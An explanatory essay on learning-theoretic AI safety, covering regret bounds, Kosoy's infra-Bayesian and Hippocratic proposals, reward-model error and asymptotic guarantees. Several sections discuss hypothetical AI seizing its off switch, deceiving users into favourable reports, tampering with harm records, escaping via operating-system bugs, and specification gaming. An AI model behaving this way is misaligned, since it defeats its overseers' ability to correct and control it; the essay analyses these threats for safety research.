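|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In the risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Adding exploration by Thompson sampling hardly helps the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose median regret is still 595.2. In the mostly safe worlds, however, the infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm gives more reward and then avoids it. Its median regret there is 39.6, about 100 times that of the Bayesian. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so this is equivalent to 99 such pulls.

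Aryal and colleagues also tested a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α dollars on average, and taking both earns 11 − 10α. Taking only the opaque box is therefore better when α is above 0.55. The agent followed the best policy, taking one box above this level and both below it. It had nothing to learn, though, because its designers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

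All these problems have few possible outcomes and no states. The code keeps the calculations manageable by storing only the corner points of the agent's set of beliefs. The agent can't yet plan over several steps or use a neural network to handle a large class of hypotheses.

### From bandits to a model of the world

Kosoy regards the results on linear bandits as a test on a toy model. Researchers often start with linear problems because they know how to prove things about them. The test showed that infra-Bayesian learning doesn't need an infeasible amount of data on these problems, at least in the sense that regret grows like √T. She leaves open whether these algorithms or their descendants will be part of the eventual theory of learning.

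A bandit also has no lasting state. The adversary may remember what the agent did, but the agent can get at least V on average in every round by choosing the right arm, so no mistake is permanent. Appel and Kosoy's result for environments with states limits the damage from mistakes by restarting the agent after each episode. It also treats every state separately. A world described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, so the factor s^(3/2) in the bound is about a billion. Kosoy and Pathak hope that their methods will lead to efficient learners for this setting.

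In all of these results, someone supplies the hypothesis class in advance. For the traffic lights, Kosoy suggests that engineers start with a model or simulation of traffic, then decide which of its unknown quantities stay roughly constant and which can change unpredictably. The agent learns the constant ones and guards against changes in the others. If a heatwave doubles the number of leisure trips, every hypothesis in the class is false and the guarantee no longer applies. The engineers could instead let the total number of trips vary unpredictably, but the agent would then have less to learn and would be measured against a lower reward. An agent with a rich model of the world would have to work out for itself which regularities it can rely on.

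## How would a bound on regret make an agent safe?

A regret bound limits how much reward an agent loses, so it protects people only if dangerous behaviour always loses a lot of reward. To get from a regret bound to safety, designers need:

- an objective for which every agent that comes close to the maximum score is safe,
- a proof that their agent comes that close, and
- good reason to believe that the proof's assumptions hold for the real system.

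### The off switch

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains this reasoning in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, using the example of an AI system that might seize control of its own off switch. Many alignment researchers expect capable systems to do this, because a system can't pursue its goal once it's off. In an argument of Kosoy's type, a theorem shows that the agent scores well, without needing to mention switches. Seizing the switch would lead to a bad score, so the agent won't do it.

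Suppose seizing the switch always lowers the agent's expected reward by at least 100, compared with the best action available at that moment. If its total regret is at most 1, the probability that it ever seizes the switch is at most 1%, because a higher probability would by itself raise the regret above 1.

This depends entirely on the penalty of 100. If the objective counts only the parcels a robot sorts, seizing the switch may raise the score, because the robot can't sort parcels while it is off. In that case, the best policy seizes the switch, and a robot that leaves it alone may have high regret.

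### Doing no worse than the user alone

In 2021 Kosoy proposed an objective she calls the Hippocratic principle. Under it, an AI should not do worse, judged by its user's own beliefs, than the user would have done alone. A user who already has such an AI expects to do at least as well by running it as by continuing to look for a better design.

In symbols, the principle requires that

average over u of max(0, V_u(user alone) − V_u(with the AI)) ≤ ε.

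Each u is a possible world, including the user's habits and values, and the average is weighted by the AI's prior. V_u is the expected value of the situation to the user at the moment of measurement, and ε is a small tolerance. The inequality has to hold for every rule for choosing when to measure, so the AI can't make things worse now in the hope of making up for it later.

The maximum with 0 stops gains in one world from cancelling losses in another. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and an AI would raise the user's chance of success by 30 percentage points in one and lower it by 10 in the other. The average effect is a gain of 10 points, but the left-hand side includes only the loss, which averages to 5 points, so the AI violates the principle if ε is 1 point.

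An AI can always satisfy the principle by doing nothing. Kosoy's timeline-driven learning is a sketch of how it could satisfy the principle and still help.

### The best of five samples

The user and the AI share a keyboard, and at each step the AI either acts or lets the user act, as in delegative reinforcement learning. The user also regularly reports a timeline, which gives the chances that they will succeed or fail within the next hour, the next day and so on if they continue without help. By watching, the AI learns what the user tends to do and which actions tend to improve later reports.

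An AI that did whatever most improved the user's reports would be dangerous. Eating a cannabis brownie, for example, might make the user more optimistic but less likely to succeed. Kosoy counts this kind of corruption as failure, but the AI can't rely on a corrupted user to report it.

The AI therefore draws five random samples from its model of what the user might do in the next hour, and carries out the one it expects to lead to the best report. This is a form of quantilization, which means choosing at random from the best few options of an ordinary distribution instead of searching for the best option. Suppose the user accurately reports a 1% chance of failing within the hour. In the worst case, the AI mistakes every disastrous plan for an excellent one, so it picks a disastrous plan whenever one appears among the five. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Taking the best of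 five can make any plan at most five times as likely, so the risk can't exceed 5%. If the AI had searched all possible plans for the one with the best predicted report, the risk could have been 100%.

The same selection makes good plans more likely. If the user has an excellent idea in one hour out of five, five samples include at least one such idea 67% of the time.

The AI can then compare the risk with the benefit. Suppose the user currently has a 30% chance of eventual success, and the AI expects to raise this to 40% if nothing goes wrong. A 5% risk of disaster lowers the 40% to 38%, which is still better than 30%, so the AI takes over for the hour. If it could raise the chance only to 31%, the same risk would lower that to about 29.5%, and it would let the user continue. After an hour, the user makes a new report and the AI decides again.

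The AI plans only an hour ahead because users mostly want help with tasks they would probably fail at. Suppose that, of 100 complete plans the user might follow, one succeeds and five end with a deceived user reporting success. If the AI chose the plan with the best final report, it would usually pick one that deceives the user. Failure of any kind is unlikely within a single hour, so a better report at the end of that hour is probably genuine.

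The scheme needs a learning guarantee because the AI's model of the user is never perfect. Each prediction about the user's next actions or reports can be compared with what the user later does, so ordinary learning theory applies. A bound on the prediction errors gives a bound on the additional risk. According to Byrnes, the scheme is attractive because it can be safe with imperfect predictions, as long as the errors stay below a known size.

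The scheme also requires less of people than Kosoy's earlier work did. In delegative reinforcement learning, the adviser must never enter a trap, and an agent may often repeat a fatal error that the adviser makes only rarely. In this scheme, the user may take small risks, as long as they estimate them accurately, and the AI multiplies each risk by at most five per hour. To resist being modified, the AI would need a plan that the user might plausibly have followed unaided and that ends in a favourable report. Kosoy thinks such a plan is unlikely to exist.

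Restricting the AI to plausible human actions limits what it can achieve. In chess, it would play like its user on a very lucky day, and Kosoy accepts that this may not be enough against an AI that simply plays to win. She offers the sampling method as evidence that an AI can satisfy the principle and be useful, and allows that better methods may exist.

### When the reward is only an estimate

Developers of language models often train one network, a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer, then train another network to get high scores from it. A regret bound for the second network would limit how much it loses as scored by the reward model, which may differ from how much it loses as rated by people.

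*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* asks how accurate a learned reward function must be to guarantee a regret bound on the true objective. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, part of this agenda, Fluri and colleagues conclude that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

For example, suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers. The best has a true value of 0.9, and one harmful answer has a true value of 0. The reward model scores every answer correctly except the harmful one, which it scores as 1. If the training data contain all the answers equally often, the average error is 0.001. But a network that maximizes the learned reward gives the harmful answer every time, so its regret is 0.9 per question. With a million possible answers, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the regret would be the same.

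A limit on the largest error would prevent this. If the reward model is never wrong by more than δ, the answer it scores highest is at most 2δ worse than the best one. But δ has to be small compared with the differences that matter. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that two reward functions can be arbitrarily close by a common measure of distance and still rank all policies in opposite orders. For example, one might give 0.001 for the first of two actions and 0 for the second, while the other does the reverse.

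Limiting how far the network moves from the training data also helps. If it makes no answer more than five times as common as in the data, the average error on its answers is at most five times the training error, or 0.005 in the example. The same calculation showed that the risk in timeline-driven learning stayed below 5%. The limit also has the same drawback, because an excellent answer can't become more than five times as common either.

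In practice, developers control this movement with a parameter, λ. A common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the learned reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimization. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as

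r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is the true chance that people would accept the answer, s is some irrelevant feature that the rating data happened to reward, and α measures how well the two objectives agree.

Suppose a model chooses equally often between a careful answer that people accept 90% of the time and a confident one that they accept 30% of the time. The irrelevant feature is a confident tone, so s is 0 for the careful answer and 1 for the confident one. With α = 0.5, the learned rewards are 0.45 and 0.65. People accept 60% of the model's answers before training, 57% after training with λ = 1, and 37% after training with λ = 0.1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* also gives a two-answer example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate, even though the reward seemed to predict acceptance well in the training data.

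In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues (2023) found that in many simulated environments, optimizing an imperfect reward improves performance on the true objective at first but lowers it past some critical point. They derived a rule for stopping early that provably avoids this decline, along with regret bounds for the result. They also developed a training method that maximizes worst-case reward when the true reward is uncertain.

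Sometimes researchers can measure the difference between the two objectives directly. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent in a simulated cleaning task found two ways to raise its stated reward without doing the intended job. The researchers added a cost for these tricks and proved an exact equation linking the stated reward, the true reward and the cost. With a strict limit on the cost, the equation guarantees a minimum true reward. But the researchers designed the cost around tricks they had already seen, whereas Kosoy hopes for guarantees that also cover failures nobody has thought of.

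### A few terrible decisions

Even with the right objective, an agent with low total regret can cause a disaster near the end of its run. Suppose an agent runs for a million steps with a regret of at most 1,000. The best policy earns a reward of 1 per step, and an agent that seizes its off switch earns nothing from then on. Seizing it halfway through loses 500,000 in reward, so the agent can do this with a probability of at most 0.2%. Seizing it in the last 1,000 steps loses at most 1,000, so the bound holds even if the agent is certain to do it.

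Adding a huge penalty for seizing the switch doesn't automatically solve this. Standard regret bounds grow in proportion to the range of possible rewards. A penalty that makes the range a million times wider also makes the bound a million times larger, unless the proof uses some further fact about the penalty.

A regret bound is most useful in what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a low-stakes situation, where any small number of decisions matters very little. Making 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions might be acceptable when sorting email, but not when running a nuclear reactor. According to Byrnes, Kosoy's programme deals with traps separately, by letting a person explore, so that the remaining decisions are low-stakes.

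Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, try to limit the risk of each action instead. They consider a set of theories of the world that are all equally consistent with the evidence. One is correct, but nobody knows which. If only the correct theory predicts a danger, a majority vote among the theories will miss it. The highest probability of harm that any theory predicts is a safe upper limit, because the correct theory's prediction can't be higher.

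Real theories are not equally plausible, and one far-fetched theory shouldn't be enough to rule out every action. For each theory, the method multiplies the theory's current probability by the probability of harm it predicts for the proposed action. The limit is the probability of harm predicted by the theory with the largest product. If the limit is too high, the system rejects the action.

For example, suppose the true theory has a probability of 60% and predicts a 2% chance of harm, so the product is 0.012. Another theory has a probability of 10% and predicts a 50% chance of harm, so its product is 0.05. Because the second product is larger, the method uses 50% as its upper limit on the chance of harm and probably rejects an action that was fairly safe.

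The limit is always high enough once the true theory is the most probable, because a less probable theory can have a higher product only if it predicts more harm. Before that point, the limit can be too low. For example, if the true theory has a probability of 10% and predicts a 30% chance of harm, its product is 0.03. A false theory with a probability of 80% that predicts a 5% chance of harm has a product of 0.04, so the method reports a limit of 5% when the real risk is 30%.

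Bengio and colleagues prove that if the data are independent samples from a fixed source, the true theory eventually becomes and remains the most probable, as long as its prior probability is above zero. This result doesn't establish how much data that takes. They prove separate bounds for data that are not independent, which is the more relevant case for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. All their bounds hold only with some probability, and tighter bounds generally hold with lower probability.

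Unlike a regret bound, this method needs no dangerous exploration and doesn't require the agent to be good at its task. But it doesn't ensure that the agent will be useful, since it may reject almost everything. As with a slightly fallible mentor, small risks add up over many actions. Developers don't have to write a rule that defines harm, but they need data about it, and Bengio and colleagues leave collecting that data to future work. They also note that an agent could tamper with the record so that harm goes unrecorded.

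### Has the hard part disappeared?

Byrnes is suspicious of how easily the regret argument deals with the off switch. When he considers any specific algorithm that might reach human-level intelligence, proving that it would leave its off switch alone seems very hard. Kosoy replies that proofs in cryptography also cover every possible attack within their assumptions, without listing the attacks. Such proofs take a lot of work to find, and she expects the same for AI.

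Byrnes argues more specifically that researchers would have to solve the original safety problem before they could prove the bound. Suppose some type of algorithm tends to misunderstand its goal as its picture of the world changes, and that this lowers its score unless a special component prevents the misunderstanding. Then no theorem can give a good regret bound for every algorithm of that type. A valid proof has to include the component and show that it works.

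Byrnes expects this to happen with any algorithm that is good at forming new concepts. In timeline-driven learning, for instance, the user may be about to write down an original idea about AI alignment, and to predict how this will turn out, the AI must already have had the idea and worked through its consequences. Byrnes doubts that an algorithm could do this just by adjusting the probabilities of a list of hypotheses. He compares developing concepts to playing a video game, in which each move opens up many others and the player often learns only later which ones were good. The AI would have to try out lines of thought and learn which were worthwhile.

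An AI that helps to invent microscopes might notice that lenses are related to some area of mathematics and decide to study that area first, which would require setting subgoals and planning how to reach them. But an AI that plans how to understand microscopes better also has a reason to stop people from turning it off. This would be inner misalignment, because the system was trained to make accurate predictions and is now pursuing something else. Byrnes thinks inner misalignment could arise whether gradient descent produces the planner by accident or programmers build one whose goals depend on a learned model of the world.

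Kosoy agrees that a capable AI has to learn how to think, and she is trying to include this in her theory by treating using a computer as one of the agent's actions. She denies that her approach works only for simple algorithms that update a list of probabilities. Many different algorithms could satisfy a regret bound, and she argues that every reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including deep ones, satisfies some version of it.

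She also says that inner misalignment does appear in her theory, as malign hypotheses. An agent might come to believe a hypothesis that contains a hostile agent. If that hypothesis predicts accurately until a critical moment, there will be no evidence against it before then.

If someone proved a strong enough bound for the whole system, a hostile planner inside it could not often cause harm that is very bad according to the objective. Byrnes's objection doesn't refute this inference, but it gives a reason to doubt that such a proof is feasible. The infra-Bayesian algorithms with proved bounds don't settle whether it is, because they solve bandit problems or work in small environments and don't have to invent concepts.

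The proof would also cover only the outputs included in its model. An AI might behave well in everything it types while using a bug in the operating system to send messages over the internet. Kosoy has suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. This could in principle isolate the AI from the machine it runs on, but computing on encrypted data this way is extremely slow.

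### Learning the user's goals

Kosoy's most ambitious proposal for a safe objective is Physicalist Superimitation, which she describes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. The AI would work out what its user wants and pursue it more effectively than the user could. For each hypothesis about the universe, it would:

1. find all the agents that exist according to that hypothesis,
2. identify the user, for example as the agent that exchanged signals with the AI most directly when it was first switched on,
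3. infer the user's goals from the program that the user's mind runs, including what they would do in situations that never occurred.

The AI would then choose the policy that best achieves the user's goals on average over the hypotheses. It would infer these goals from the user as the user was before the AI began to influence them, to remove any incentive to change the goals.

Kosoy counts an AI as aligned if it approximately maximizes the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. An AI with the right goals could still fail if its beliefs differ too much from the user's. For example, a powerful AI might decide that it is probably in a simulation, because somebody would have more reason to simulate a powerful AI than an ordinary person. It might then act to please the imagined simulators. Kosoy tries to avoid this with infra-Bayesian physicalism, a version of her theory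 in which hypotheses describe the universe as a whole and don't treat the agent's own observations as special. She conjectures that two agents that reason this way will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

Nobody has proved this conjecture, and it is unclear whether people resemble these agents closely enough for it to apply to them. Nobody has proved that the AI could infer a person's goals accurately enough to improve on what the person does, either. The original version of infra-Bayesian physicalism also can't assign a negative value to running a computation, so the AI would ignore a user's wish that some computation, such as a simulation of suffering, should not happen. Kosoy has since outlined a possible solution. In 2023 she described the whole proposal as informal and said that even a simplified mathematical model was still to come.

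## What does a guarantee in the limit say about an agent at a finite time?

A safety argument based on regret works only if the agent's regret is small within the time that people run it. Many learning theorems instead describe what happens as some quantity grows without limit, such as the agent's learning time, the range of hypotheses it considers or the amount of computation it uses. One theorem can involve several of these quantities.

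### Time, hypotheses and computation

AIXI is optimal on average whether its lifetime is ten steps or infinite, so its optimality doesn't depend on taking a limit in time. But it requires an unlimited hypothesis class and unlimited computation.

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that an ideal agent can guide practical research only if it has an "anytime algorithm", a program whose guesses eventually settle on the right answer even if nobody can tell when. They prove that AIXI in its original form, with an endless lifetime, has no such program. One difficulty is that when two actions are equally good, each may look slightly better in turn as a program refines its estimates, so its guesses may never settle. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this, because it can keep its current choice until another looks clearly better.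 With this change and a different formula for future reward, the agent has an anytime algorithm.

With an unlimited hypothesis class, guarantees usually hold only in the limit of infinite time. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demo of agents like AIXI, explains that in general we can compare such an agent with the optimal policy only in the limit, because the time it needs to learn depends on the environment. Suppose a class contains the password game for every length of password. An agent that tries all the passwords in turn eventually gets into any terminal, so its average loss per step goes to zero in each game. But because the passwords can be arbitrarily long, no fixed number of steps is enough for every game. After a trillion steps, for example, the agent has almost certainly failed to open a terminal with a 60-bit password.

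Logical induction, which assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, also has a guarantee that holds in the limit of time. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. They require that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Their algorithm meets this requirement with a finite amount of computation each day, though they did not try to keep that amount small.

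A finite-time regret bound removes the limit in time but not necessarily the other limits. Appel and Kosoy's bounds, for example, hold after any number of rounds but come with no efficient algorithm. UCRL2's guarantee needs none of the three limits, but it covers a much narrower class of environments.

| Result | Time | Hypotheses | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI's optimality on average | Any lifetime | Every computable environment | Unlimited |
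| Logical induction | Unlimited | Every polynomial-time trader | Finite each day, but impractical |
| UCRL2's regret bound | Any finite number of steps | Decision processes with S states, A actions and a finite diameter | Practical if there are few states |

### A million bad steps

Suppose an agent's average loss per step goes to zero in every environment of some class without traps. If we change the agent so that it takes the worst available action for its first million steps and only then starts to learn, its average loss still goes to zero, so it has the same guarantee as before. With rewards between 0 and 1, the change adds about a million to its regret, plus the reward it loses while getting back to a good state. This raises its average loss by about 0.001 after a billion steps and by about 0.000001 after a trillion.

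The same argument works for any finite number of steps and any behaviour during them. Therefore, nothing an agent does in a human lifetime could refute a guarantee that holds only in the limit.

A stricter condition on the limit still guarantees nothing about an agent at a finite time. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines a weak standard that lets an agent make serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a shrinking share of its time. The paper mentions a stricter alternative, in which the number of serious mistakes must grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of steps. Mistakes would then be much rarer in the long run, but the agent could still make a million of them at the start.

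Garrabrant and colleagues proved the equivalent result for logical induction, which treats probabilities as market prices. If every price were set to zero on the 23rd day, the sequence of prices would still meet the logical induction criterion, because a trader can gain only a finite amount from one day's prices and the criterion rules out only unlimited profits.

They also proved that no program can calculate how long the prices take to become accurate. Suppose a program could calculate a deadline for any statement and any margin, after which the statement's price would always stay within that margin of $1 if the statement is provable. We could then decide whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price misses a deadline. The search finds a proof if there is one. Otherwise, the price settles below $1 and misses the deadline for a small enough margin.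 But logicians have shown that no program can decide provability for every statement in a theory that can describe computer programs, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls the guarantees of logical induction purely asymptotic. She also expects that learning from a fixed sequence of theorems, as the algorithm does, is astronomically inefficient. An agent with limited time would have to choose which computations to run.

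### Postponing the hard part

Limits can also make a slow algorithm count as a fast one. Suppose a learning problem comes in different sizes n, and the only known learner needs 2^n steps of computation. Kosoy and Pathak describe a trick, which they credit to Pitt, that turns this learner into a polynomial-time one with sublinear regret.

The new learner acts arbitrarily for the first 2^n rounds and then starts the old learner's computation. The usual definition of efficiency allows computing time to grow polynomially with the number of rounds as well as with n, so after 2^n rounds a computation of 2^n steps counts as efficient. For any fixed n the wasted period is finite, so the average loss per round still goes to zero. But for n = 50, the learner wastes about 10^15 rounds.

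It isn't enough to require that regret also grow only polynomially with n. Consider a limit of

n · T / log₂ T,

which is proportional to n and sublinear in T. During the first 2^n rounds, log₂ T is at most n, so the limit is at least T and the learner can lose everything without exceeding it. Afterwards the limit keeps growing and leaves room for the earlier loss.

Kosoy and Pathak therefore require regret of at most p(n) · T^(1−a), where p is a polynomial and a is a fixed positive number. If p(n) = n² and a = 1/2, the bound for n = 50 after 2^50 rounds is 2,500 × 2^25, or about 8 × 10^10. A learner that has wasted all those rounds may have lost about 10^15, more than 10,000 times the bound. Another choice of p and a might allow a delay of 2^n rounds when n = 50, but no choice allows it for every n, because 2^(an) eventually outgrows every polynomial.

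This rules out the trick but doesn't guarantee that a learner is practical. If a = 0.01, halving the average loss takes 2^100 times as many rounds. We have to substitute actual values into a bound to tell whether it is useful for a particular agent.

### When UCRL2's bound becomes informative

Consider an environment with 100 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 10 and rewards between 0 and 1. The bound that Jaksch and colleagues proved for UCRL2 tells us something only when it is below T, the largest possible regret:

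34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)) < T.

Squaring both sides and dividing by T gives

With D = 10, S = 100 and A = 10, the condition T > 34² · D² · S² · A · ln(T/δ) becomes T > 1.156 × 10^10 × ln(T/δ).

If we accept a 5% chance that the bound fails, the logarithm is about 29.6 at the crossing point, and T is about 3.4 × 10^11. An agent that takes 1,000 steps per second needs almost 11 years to take that many steps. After its first million steps, the bound limits its regret to about 440 million, although it can't have lost more than one million. Guaranteeing an average loss of at most 0.1 per step takes about 4 × 10^13 steps, or more than 1,200 years at that rate.

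UCRL2 may well learn much faster than its regret bound guarantees. The environment has only 1,000 combinations of state and action. If the agent needed 10 steps to reach each one, it could try each of them 1,000 times in about 10 million steps. Without its constant and logarithm, the bound would also fall below T after 10 million steps, so describing it as "of order DS√(AT)" understates the waiting time by a factor of about 34,000.

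Regret bounds can take far longer to become informative if the environment may change. Jaksch and colleagues also prove a bound for a version of UCRL2 that restarts regularly to handle such changes. If the environment may change just once, that bound becomes informative only after about 5 × 10^18 steps.

Later bounds are better, but some have conditions of their own. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds For Reinforcement Learning*, study environments with a fixed horizon of H steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound is

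√(HSAT) + H²S²A + H√T.

With H = 10 and the same numbers of states and actions, the middle term is 10 million. It doesn't grow with T, so it doesn't affect the rate, but it keeps the bound above T for the first 10 million steps. The √(HSAT) term, which gives the bound its good rate, is smaller than the middle term until step 10^10.

### Approximation or idealization?

UCRL2's bound is loose, but it does describe UCRL2. Applying it to a neural network raises a different problem, which a distinction from the philosophy of science helps to describe. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, defines an approximation as an inexact description of the system we are interested in, and an idealization as another system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties roughly match those of the first. Suppose a stone has just begun to fall through thin air. Its speed is roughly gt, where g is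 the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time since it was dropped, so giving its speed as gt is an approximation. A stone in a vacuum, which falls at exactly that speed, is an idealization.

We can always turn an idealization into an approximation by keeping the description and dropping the imaginary system. We can't always turn an approximation into an idealization, because there may be no system that fits the description exactly. The ratio of a sphere's surface to its volume is 3/r, which approaches zero as the radius r grows, so zero is a good approximation for a huge sphere. But there is no infinite sphere with a ratio of zero, because no point is infinitely far from a centre. In other cases an infinite system exists but lacks the properties that the approximation describes.

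This can happen with agents too. Suppose an agent can end a game at any step n and collect a single reward of 1 − 1/n. If the game lasts at most 100 steps, the best plan is to wait until the last one and collect 0.99. With a million steps, the same plan earns 0.999999. As the game gets longer, the reward approaches 1, but the agent stops later and later. In the limit, it never stops and earns nothing.

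Whether a regret result is an approximation depends on the system we apply it to. If UCRL2 is playing a simulated game with 100 states, its finite-time bound describes that program inexactly, and poorly for the first 3.4 × 10^11 steps. "Sublinear regret" also describes the program, and we don't have to imagine an agent that has run forever to use it. But unless we know how quickly the average loss falls, we can't tell how accurate the description is at any given step.

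AIXI, by contrast, is an idealization of every agent that anyone could build. For a trained network, so is UCRL2. Its bound contains no infinities, but the network doesn't keep UCRL2's margins of error or compute its optimistic policies, so the theorem describes a different system. Replacing an optimal agent with a low-regret one may give us a more realistic idealization, but to get an approximation, somebody has to prove a bound for the network's own training method or measure the network's regret. (Theorems about infinitely wide networks take a limit of the network itself, which raises the question of whether real networks are wide enough.)

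Idealizations can still be useful for studying particular properties. In Norton's example, a clay brick is a good stand-in for a wooden block when we want to know how it stacks, but not whether it floats. Similarly, a low-regret agent might match a network's total reward but behave differently in an unfamiliar environment. Norton's rule for physics is that when the properties of an infinite system differ from those of the finite ones, the finite ones take priority. Applied to AI, this rule makes a trained network's behaviour evidence against an idealization that fails to match it.

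### What limits are good for

Defenders of asymptotic theory can argue that limits show what agents can learn at all, which is a good defense of impossibility results. An agent facing the two doors can't guarantee sublinear regret even with unlimited time and computation, so a trained network with the same information can't either. Positive results in the limit are much less informative about an agent at a finite time. The agent that tries every password eventually learns to open a terminal with a 60-bit password, but at 1,000 keystrokes per second this takes about a billion years on average.

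They can also argue that once researchers know something is learnable, they can improve the rate. Researchers have done this repeatedly. According to Jaksch and colleagues, the guarantees for two well-known earlier algorithms translate into regret of order T^(2/3) at best, which UCRL2 reduced to √T. Jaksch and colleagues also mention earlier bounds that grow only like log T but include an additional term that is exponential in the number of states. They proved a logarithmic bound under weaker assumptions. For the environment with 100 states, the analysis by Fruit and colleagues reduces the wait from 10 million steps to 50,000 if each action can lead to at most five states, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

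But some rates can't improve. Nobody can find a computable deadline for logical induction or a general way to guess passwords faster. A better rate for UCRL2 also doesn't give us one for a neural network. Kosoy's claim that deep reinforcement learning algorithms satisfy some regret bound is also about the limit. In her reply to Byrnes in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she says that researchers can't yet describe the right prior or the rate. Until they can, the claim can't be tested, because it is compatible with anything a network does in a finite time.

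The last defence is that lower bounds apply to every algorithm, including trained networks. This is true, and the lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues doesn't need a limit in time. With 100 states and 10 actions, it requires a diameter of at least 40. For that diameter and any T of at least 40,000, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least

0.015 · √(40 × 100 × 10 × T) = 3√T

in some environment of this size. After a million steps, that is a loss of 3,000, or 0.3% of the largest possible loss. UCRL2's upper bound for the same case is about 1.8 billion, so between them the two theorems allow almost any result.

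The environment that causes this loss can also differ between algorithms. A network trained on many similar tasks may do far better than 3√T on the next one, even if it would do worse in an environment it never meets. The lower bound rules out a guarantee of doing better in every environment of this size, but developers may need their network to do well in only a few.

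## Do the theoretical bounds describe what deep networks do?

Kosoy claims that every reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm satisfies some regret bound, meaning that its average regret must vanish in the limit relative to some natural prior over environments. She includes deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses actions or estimates their value, although researchers can't yet describe the right prior or how fast the regret vanishes. As a possible starting point, she cites a result by Allen-Zhu and colleagues that three-layer networks trained on a fixed data set can learn any function that a similar network with sufficiently smooth neurons could express.

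According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the prior should favour hypotheses with short descriptions, be rich enough to model the real world, and allow an agent to find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in reasonable time. If there are no traps, a fast algorithm should also have a good regret bound under this prior. Nobody has written down such a prior, but Kosoy thinks it plausible that transformers, the networks behind current language models, already learn as if they had it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists finding such a prior as an open question because it wants guarantees for agents that can run on today's largest computers.

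### What counts as a natural prior?

Without the word "natural", the claim is almost empty. A gambler who always plays the left-hand slot machine has zero regret under a prior that contains only casinos where that machine is better. A prior can be chosen this way for almost any algorithm. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior does this even though it gives every computable environment some weight. A goal can also be chosen to fit the algorithm, since *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that any policy is Bayes-optimal if the agent's goal is to follow exactly that policy.

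Another problem is that Kosoy could dismiss any counterexample, because she says that an algorithm without such a guarantee doesn't deserve to be called "reasonable".

To test the claim, researchers would have to choose the prior and the rate before seeing the results. For example, they could choose a language for describing environments and halve an environment's probability for each extra bit in its description. They could then draw environments from this prior and measure a network's regret. The claim would gain support if one prior predicted how quickly several kinds of network learn, and lose support if networks kept failing in environments with high prior probability for longer than the predicted rate allows.

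### Networks that learn to act like Bayesians

Researchers can choose the prior by meta-training a network, that is, training it on many tasks drawn from some distribution. Each episode presents a new task, which the network must infer from its observations. At test time its weights stay fixed, so it adapts only through its memory. Training adjusts the weights to raise the network's average score over the distribution. A network that reached the highest possible average would be Bayes-optimal by definition, with the distribution of tasks as its prior.

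Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested how close trained networks come to optimal behavior. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all with 20-step episodes and simple enough for them to compute the Bayes-optimal solution. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents.

The networks' internal states also corresponded closely to the Bayesian's. To predict a biased coin, a Bayesian only has to count heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same state. Mikulik and colleagues could reliably translate the networks' states into the Bayesian's, but the reverse translation was sometimes inaccurate. They suspect that the networks also stored unnecessary details, such as the order of the tosses. They warn that in more complex tasks, the network may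 be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may not find it.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of tasks. In one experiment, the probability of each bit depended on a varying number of earlier bits. The largest transformer matched the Bayes-optimal predictor on sequences of 256 bits, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the transformers failed, but LSTMs, an older type of network with a built-in memory, still predicted well.

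This failure is evidence that the transformers had not learned a general preference for simple explanations, because a longer sequence from the same source has an equally simple explanation. Kosoy could reply that the longer sequences were outside the training distribution, but then the prior describes the training data and doesn't predict what the network will do on other inputs.

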